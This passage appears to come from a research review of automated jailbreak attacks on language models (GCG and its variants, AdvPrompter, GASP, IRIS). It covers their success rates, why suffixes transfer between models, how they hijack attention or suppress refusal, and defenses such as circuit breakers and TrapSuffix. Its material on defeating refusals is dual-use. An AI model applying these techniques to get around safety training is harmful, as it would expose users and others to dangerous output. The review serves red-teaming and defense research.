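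Repeated tries help even when the prompt stays the same. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, ran several attacks on 100 HarmBench requests and compared one reply per request with 50:

| Target model | GCG, 1 reply | GCG, 50 replies | AutoDAN, 1 reply | AutoDAN, 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% | 61% | 96% |
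| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% | 71% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 12% | 1% | 8% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 6% | 37% | 1% | 4% |

Circuit breakers are a defense that trains a model to disrupt its own internal representations of harmful content. Under GCG, Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when judged on one reply but less safe when judged on 50, so ranking models by single replies can mislead developers.

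More replies also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Beyer and colleagues had people check 400 replies that the judge had counted as harmful, and report that only 59% of the single-reply successes were actually harmful. In the 50-reply runs, they checked cases in which the judge had counted just one reply as harmful, and it was right in 54% of them. Applying these rates to GCG on Gemma gives a success rate of 15% with one reply and at least 39% with 50, so the rate still rises with more replies. Their own corrected figures of 20% and 70% are higher, and seem to assume a more accurate judge than the one they describe.

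One GCG step takes about as much computation as generating 92 replies, and one AutoDAN step about as much as 322. Beyer and colleagues found that shifting computation from search to sampling could achieve the same success with up to a hundred times less computation. They also found that GCG's search makes refusals rarer but hardly changes how harmful the remaining replies are. AutoDAN's search had little effect on most of the models, largely because its handwritten seed prompts already worked well on the weaker ones.

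They then tried a loss with no target reply, which only makes the first token of the reply as unpredictable as possible. Against Llama 3.1, its success rate with one sampled reply was 29%, compared with 37% for GCG's usual loss. With 50 sampled replies, it did slightly better than the usual loss, at 84% to 79%. An attacker who can sample many replies may only need to make the model less sure of its opening refusal.

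### AmpleGCG-Plus: fewer tries and stricter judges

*AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) improved the training data. The original classifier had accepted many replies that were neither refusals nor harmful. In one, Llama 2 treated the gibberish as a search pattern in computer code and explained what it would match. The new version uses HarmBench's stricter classifier and trains on all of the roughly five million pairs that pass, compared with 58,000 pairs for the original.

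Kumar and colleagues also found that pretraining on ordinary language helps a generator write gibberish suffixes. With the original training data and 100 tries, a generator built on a pretrained model reached 93%, compared with 78% for one trained from scratch.

When both classifiers had to agree, the original AmpleGCG's success rate on Llama 2 with 200 tries fell from 99% to 90%. AmpleGCG-Plus reached 90% with 100 tries and 95% with 200. About 10 of its 200 suffixes (5%) worked per request, compared with 7 for the original.

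On GPT-4, the success rate with 200 tries rose from 6% to 12%, or to 22% with a small addition to the suffixes. On the newer GPT-4o, it rose only from 16% to 18%. Against Llama 2 with circuit breakers, AmpleGCG-Plus failed on all 100 test requests. On the full AdvBench set, it got past the defense on 10 of 520 requests, but only 65 of some 104,000 suffixes worked, or about one in 1,600.

### AdvPrompter and GASP: readable suffixes

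In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to write suffixes in ordinary language. They had no readable suffixes to train it on, so they alternated between two steps. First, a search built suffixes from words the generator proposed, favoring those that read naturally and made the desired reply more likely. Then they trained the generator on the results, which improved its proposals for the next round. The search used the target model's token probabilities but no gradients.

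The loss weights the $t$-th token of the target reply by $1/t$, so earlier tokens count more. In the ten-token example, this weighting would reverse the ranking, with a loss of 2.32 for suffix A and 0.84 for suffix B.

Training takes about 16 hours on two A100s for a 7-billion-parameter target, after which each suffix takes one or two seconds. On Vicuna 7B, the suffixes had a perplexity of 12, against about 91,000 for GCG's. These are the success rates on test requests, with refusal phrases as the judge:

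| Target | AdvPrompter, 1 try | AdvPrompter, 10 tries | AutoDAN-Zhu, 1 try | AutoDAN-Zhu, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 33.4% | 87.5% | 63.2% | 84.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.3% | 96.1% | 51.9% | 86.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 7.7% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

On Vicuna, AdvPrompter succeeds far less often than AutoDAN-Zhu with one try and slightly more often with ten. The ten-try comparison reflects a real advantage in speed, because AdvPrompter can produce ten suffixes almost as quickly as one, while AutoDAN-Zhu has to repeat its search. On Llama 2, starting AdvPrompter's training with suffixes found on a larger Vicuna model raised its ten-try success rate to 46.1%, but also raised perplexity from 87 to 159. Kumar and colleagues found that AdvPrompter's suffixes for Llama 2 could still look unnatural.

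A readable suffix can also change what the request means. In one case, a request about bullying people online turned into a question about recognizing bullying, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success.

A fast generator is also useful for safety training. Paulus and colleagues generated 2,000 prompts for each of two models and trained the models to refuse them. With six tries per request, the attack's success rate on held-out requests fell from 93% to 2% on Mistral 7B and from 82% to 4% on Vicuna 7B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, barely changed, but MMLU doesn't measure whether the models now refuse more innocent requests.

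Much of this protection was specific to the old generator. When Paulus and colleagues retrained AdvPrompter on the hardened models, it reached about a third of its original effectiveness. They suggest alternating between training the attacker and the target, but ran only one round.

*GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) removed the need for token probabilities, so its generator can train directly against a commercial model. The generator first learns from readable suffixes written by a model without safety training. It then proposes a pool of suffixes for each request, and a statistical model predicts which are worth sending to the target. A judge scores the replies, and the generator learns to prefer the suffixes that scored highest.

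GASP's success rate was 47% on GPT-4o and 59% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at a total cost of $5. In a survey of 52 people, mostly university students, 79% found GASP's prompts the easiest to read, while 16% chose AdvPrompter's.

But the scores depend heavily on the judge. With ten tries on Llama 2 7B, GASP scored 0% when judged by refusal phrases, 31% on StrongREJECT and 64% under the judge that Basani and Zhang built. The 64% deserves the least trust because GASP's generator was trained on that judge's scores. Even under that judge, GASP did no better than AdvPrompter on HarmBench requests to Llama 2 (38% against 39%).

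### Does the suffix need to fit the request?

AmpleGCG, AdvPrompter and GASP all write suffixes for a particular request. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) instead trained a small network on 1,686 GCG suffixes to produce similar ones without seeing the request. It takes 0.04 seconds per prompt, compared with 3.46 for the strongest earlier generator. They report success rates of 99% on GPT-3.5 and 45% on GPT-4o, where the best competing result with the same number of tries was less than half as high.

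This result and the 94% that GCG's saved shared suffixes reached on Llama 2 suggest that having many different, broadly effective suffixes matters more than fitting each one to its request.

Rajput and Subramanyam offer a mathematical reason why imitation should work. If $p_A$ is the distribution of the training suffixes and $p_\theta$ that of the generated ones, their average success rates satisfy

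$$|\mathrm{Succ}(p_\theta)-\mathrm{Succ}(p_A)| \le \lVert p_\theta-p_A\rVert_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no suffix in common. At a distance of 0.1, average success can differ by at most ten percentage points. But a generator that writes only new suffixes is at a distance of 1 from its training set, where the bound allows any difference in success, so the evidence for SALSA has to come from its experiments.

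### Whether to release the generators

Liao and Sun worried that malicious users could quickly deploy AmpleGCG against open and commercial models. In their closing statement, they said they would release the code for saving GCG's candidates, since GCG was already public, but share the generator only with verified organizations on request. However, the paper's introduction directs readers to hosted copies of the models.

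Kumar and colleagues then judged that releasing AmpleGCG-Plus added little risk, partly because the AmpleGCG models were already public. They also require users to state their research affiliation and intended use. This reasoning may hold for a single release, but each release makes the next one easier to justify.

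## Improved GCG variants and the limits of transfer

GCG attracted attention because suffixes made on small open models also worked on ChatGPT. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested how reliably such suffixes transfer across 13 open models. They ran GCG three times on each combination of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used, and measured how much each suffix raised ASR above the rate for requests without a suffix.

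The suffixes transferred to only some models. The average gain was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Developers had trained all three with preference optimization, which teaches a model from comparisons between better and worse replies. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples were much easier to jailbreak.

Optimizing the suffixes on preference-trained models did not help. Suffixes from Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B and vice versa, and even a direct attack on the 13B model raised ASR by only 4 percentage points on average. But preference training can't fully explain this, because GPT-3.5 was also preference-trained, and Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to it.

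They claim only that GCG seldom finds a suffix that transfers to the resistant models, not that none exists. With three searches per setting, they could easily have missed a rare one.

### The best suffix in a batch

In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang and colleagues made one GCG suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests and tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama 2, 34% of the suffixes worked on the request they were made for, but the best single suffix worked on 88% of the requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%.

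A suffix borrowed from another request can beat a tailored one because GCG doesn't always find the best suffix for a request. The search often gets stuck, and how well it does depends heavily on chance. When Huang and colleagues repeated it with ten random seeds, the resulting suffixes varied widely in how many requests they worked on. The request used for the search also mattered, since some requests yielded better suffixes than others across all ten runs.

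This variation can explain why the two studies' results differ. Suppose one search in ten produces a strongly universal suffix. Three searches will then all miss with probability $0.9^3$, or 73%, while 50 searches will find at least one with probability $1-0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%. Meade and colleagues averaged over a few searches, so their results describe a typical suffix, while Huang and colleagues picked the best of many, which shows what an attacker can get by running many searches.

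The 88% is somewhat inflated because they chose the suffix and scored it on the same 50 requests. Luck can't explain most of the score, though. Even if every suffix truly worked on half of all requests, the luckiest of 50 suffixes would score only about 66%.

The 88% is also the success rate on the model the suffix came from, so it is consistent with the finding that suffixes rarely transfer to Llama 2. For one version of Mistral, selection raised the best transfer rate from 22% to 82%, but transfer to Llama 2 and Llama 3 remained fairly low.

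Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found the same spread in a larger sample. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, they made 1,200 suffixes on the small model Gemma 2 2B, each optimized for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on at least 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The paper also compared ten single-request searches with one search over all ten requests, which takes about the same amount of compute. In five of nine comparisons across three models, at least one of the ten single-request suffixes beat the jointly optimized one.

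### Suppressing refusal

Huang and colleagues suspected that the strongest suffixes switch off refusal in general, whereas GCG's loss only rewards a particular opening to the model's reply. To test this, they used the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads). Researchers find it by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones.

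IRIS changes the search objective. It penalizes suffixes that leave activity along the refusal direction, and it replaces the stock target reply with the reply the model gives when the researchers remove that direction by hand. This objective can be used with either GCG's or AutoDAN's search.

On Llama 3, IRIS raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 58% when each suffix was used on its own request. The transfer test again tried the best suffix or prompt from Llama 3 on 50 new requests:

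| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers | Mistral with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| AutoDAN | 56% | 14% | 34% | 70% |
| IRIS with GCG | 22% | 30% | 74% | 90% |
| IRIS with AutoDAN | 76% | 52% | 46% | 56% |

The 76% success rate on GPT-4o depends on AutoDAN's human-written seed. Switching from GCG to AutoDAN raises the rate by 54 points, while adding refusal suppression to GCG raises it by 20. The fully automatic version of IRIS therefore does much worse on GPT-4o than AutoDAN alone.

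The ranking reverses on the models with circuit breakers, where IRIS with GCG is strongest. Adding IRIS to AutoDAN lowered the success rate on the defended Mistral model from 70% to 56%, though with only 50 requests that difference could be chance. A developer who tested only one of these attacks could badly misjudge a model's safety.

The results here also depend on how many prompts the attacker can try. When the attacker could try all 50 prompts on each request, IRIS with AutoDAN reached 86% on GPT-4o, while SCAV, another attack that starts from AutoDAN's seed, reached 92%, up from 60% with a single prompt. IRIS's best prompt works more widely, but that advantage matters less to an attacker with many tries.

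The prompt also did worse on unfamiliar requests. On HarmBench, as scored by the benchmark's own judge, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 76% to 56%.

### What universal suffixes do inside a model

Ben-Tov and colleagues traced how a GCG suffix affects the reply. Before a chat model answers, it processes a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of its own turn. The model uses attention to move information for its reply from the prompt into these final tokens.

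When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the final tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all of them failed. Most still failed when they also wrote an agreeable opening into the reply, so the suffix does more than produce that opening. In the reverse experiment, they copied the attention output at the final tokens from successful jailbreaks into failed ones, and most of these then succeeded.

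In successful attacks, the final tokens before the model's answer receive most of their information from the suffix and almost none from the harmful request. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. It may explain why the same suffix can work on many requests, since the model is less likely to refuse when little information about the request reaches those tokens.

More universal suffixes tended to hijack more strongly, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.55 in the most informative layer, so other properties must matter too. But rewarding hijacking during the search raised the average share of requests on which a suffix worked from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2 and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1, which suggests the relationship is causal.

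Ben-Tov and colleagues also used the finding to build a defense, which weakens the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the final tokens without retraining the model. On a set of GCG prompts chosen to succeed about 60% of the time, the defense cut the success rate to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by at most about two points. However, the prompts came from attacks on the unprotected models, and an attacker who optimized against the protected ones might do better.

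Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for statistical predictors of success. They made 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 requests, and tested them on the other requests. Three measurements helped to predict which combinations would work:

- **Initial refusal signal:** how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without a suffix.
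- **Push:** how far the suffix moves the activations away from refusal.
- **Sideways shift:** how far the suffix moves the activations in directions unrelated to refusal.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, the first of which measures refusal. If adding a suffix changes a request's activations from (3, 1) to (1, 2), the initial refusal signal is 3, the push away from refusal is 2, and the sideways shift is 1.

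The table shows how much the odds of success are multiplied when one measurement rises by one standard deviation and the other two are average:

| Measurement | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial refusal signal | 0.28 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.84 (not significant) |
| Push | 21 | 32 | 37 | 2.9 |
| Sideways shift | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.7 |

If a suffix has a 10% chance of success, a push one standard deviation stronger raises that chance to about 24% on Llama 3.2 and 80% on Llama 2. The sideways shift raises the chance of success on two models and lowers it on the other two. How close the new request was in meaning to the original barely predicted success, which fits the earlier evidence that suffixes need not match their requests.

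The strong effect of push is partly expected, since a model about to comply should show less refusal activity. Ball and colleagues therefore tested whether push has a causal effect by changing GCG's loss to reward it. On Llama 3.2, the average success rate across requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six reward strengths, but the two highest made the attack worse than ordinary GCG. So push has some causal effect, but maximizing it does not produce a strong attack.

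### Which models share weaknesses

Transfer also depends on how similar the two models are. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open models on 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. They counted two models as similar if both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their internal representations. A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the models were similar, and no very similar pair showed weak transfer.

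They then trained one model to imitate another's answers to only harmless requests. This made the two models more similar and improved transfer between them. The result may help explain why suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5, since Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's outputs.

Similarity may matter less between unrelated models. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found that similar models shared more GCG weaknesses within a model family (correlation 0.91), but the correlation was negative across families (−0.34). The paper measured similarity differently, using harmful prompts, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

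Wertheizer and colleagues nevertheless built a defense on the idea. They trained models to represent harmful prompts differently from another, fixed model, with extra training terms to preserve ordinary answers. Across five models, the highest success rate for transferred GCG attacks fell from 36% to 1.1%. Direct attacks that reword the request in natural language were harder to stop. One of these, TAP, succeeded on 42% of requests to the defended Llama 3, compared with 50% before the defense.

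Evidence on newer commercial models comes mostly from studies of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. TAP, which uses one language model to write and revise attacks on another, had some success when run directly against GPT-5. About 5% of its attempts succeeded, and in 30% of cases at least one of four attempts worked. These results may not fully apply to jailbreaks, because an injection has to make the agent take a specific action.

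### Changing the search

Most other GCG variants change one part of the original method. I-GCG uses more varied target replies, can change several tokens at once, and starts difficult searches from suffixes that worked on easier requests. GJO relaxes the target so that the model does not have to follow a fixed response format or match the end of the target reply. *SlotGCG* (2026) changes where the optimized tokens go in the prompt.

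*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao et al.) instead changes how the attacker divides the search budget. Its method, BOSS, runs ten short searches from different random seeds, continues the four most promising, and picks the best suffix found in any run. It judges a suffix by its average loss, the number of requests with a low loss, and the loss on the hardest half of the requests. The last measure matters because the average can keep improving as the loss falls on requests that already work, while the difficult ones remain unsolved.

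They optimized suffixes on Llama 2 with 20 HarmBench requests, then tested one suffix per run on 200 requests to Llama 2 and seven other models:

| Base attack | Llama 2, without BOSS | Llama 2, with BOSS | Other models, without BOSS | Other models, with BOSS | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 78.7% | 52.5% | 69.7% | 471 → 195 min |
| I-GCG | 29.8% | 66.8% | 52.7% | 69.3% | 410 → 172 min |
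| GJO | 64.3% | 82.7% | 59.1% | 71.6% | 340 → 166 min |

BOSS improved all three attacks, as one would expect if single searches vary greatly in quality. The search budget mattered more than some of the earlier improvements. Without BOSS, I-GCG did worse than ordinary GCG on Llama 2 and about the same on the other models.

Transfer still varied widely. With BOSS, GCG's suffixes worked on 93% of requests to Mistral but only 7% of those to Gemma 7B. In a second experiment, suffixes made on the model Yi worked on 17% of requests to Llama 2, up from 6.5% without BOSS.

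These results call for some caution because every test prompt also included an instruction on how the model should begin its answer, and the paper reports no success rate for that instruction without a suffix. The time savings are also puzzling, since both versions use 500 search steps in total. According to its caption, the table for the Yi experiment uses placeholders for the standard deviations.

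### Newer models and stricter judges

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three open models and compared a list of refusal phrases with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model | AdvBench, refusal phrases | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Coding requests, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
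| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 4.0% | 12.3% |

About a third of the apparent successes on the smallest model count as failures under the stricter judge. The phrase list does not work at all on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open reasoning model, because its written reasoning rarely contains the listed refusal phrases. All three models were more vulnerable to harmful coding requests, perhaps because harmful intent is harder to recognize in a programming task.

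Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better. That may be true, but the three models also differ in developer and safety training. The searches were also small, with 200 steps and 100 candidates per step, compared with 500 and 512 in the original GCG experiments. A low GCG score can mean just that the search failed, as IRIS's jump from 2% to 58% on Llama 3 shows.

Tan and colleagues also tried T-GCG, a variant that sometimes accepts a slightly worse suffix to escape dead ends. At the better of two settings, it raised the phrase-list score on Llama 3.2 to 73.6% but made no clear difference to GPT-4o's verdicts.

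### Traps for the optimizer

Defenders can try to mislead an attacker's search. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, fine-tuned models so that an optimizer tends to choose certain rare tokens that usually lead to harmless replies. The method is also meant to help defenders recognize successful attacks, since their suffixes will probably contain some of these trap tokens.

Du and colleagues tested the defense against five attacks on three models, with 100 requests for each combination. The abstract gives an average attack success rate below 0.01%, but the results table gives it as the fraction 0.01, which is about 1%. Without the defense, the average was 53%.

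The 1% figure excludes many harmful replies because Du and colleagues count a jailbreak as stopped if they can trace its suffix. Of the 1,500 attacks, 124 (about 8%) produced a harmful reply, and 109 of those were traceable. Tracing prevents harm only if the operator checks the prompt before showing the reply. It could also flag innocent users, since a single trap token marks a prompt as suspicious. The threshold guarantees only that at least 80% of ordinary prompts in the reference data contain no trap tokens.

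The defense adds almost no delay or memory use. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, stopped nearly all of the same attacks when it checked prompts in advance, but it added about two seconds per request and needed far more memory.

Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew all the trap tokens and avoided them. GCG still failed on all 25 requests to the defended Qwen 2.5 7B. However, it had succeeded on only 28% of requests to the undefended model, so the test provides little evidence about stronger searches. Such searches are becoming easier to develop. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote attack algorithms that beat more than 30 earlier ones, mostly by recombining them. The researchers argue that defenses should, at a minimum, face this kind of automated testing.
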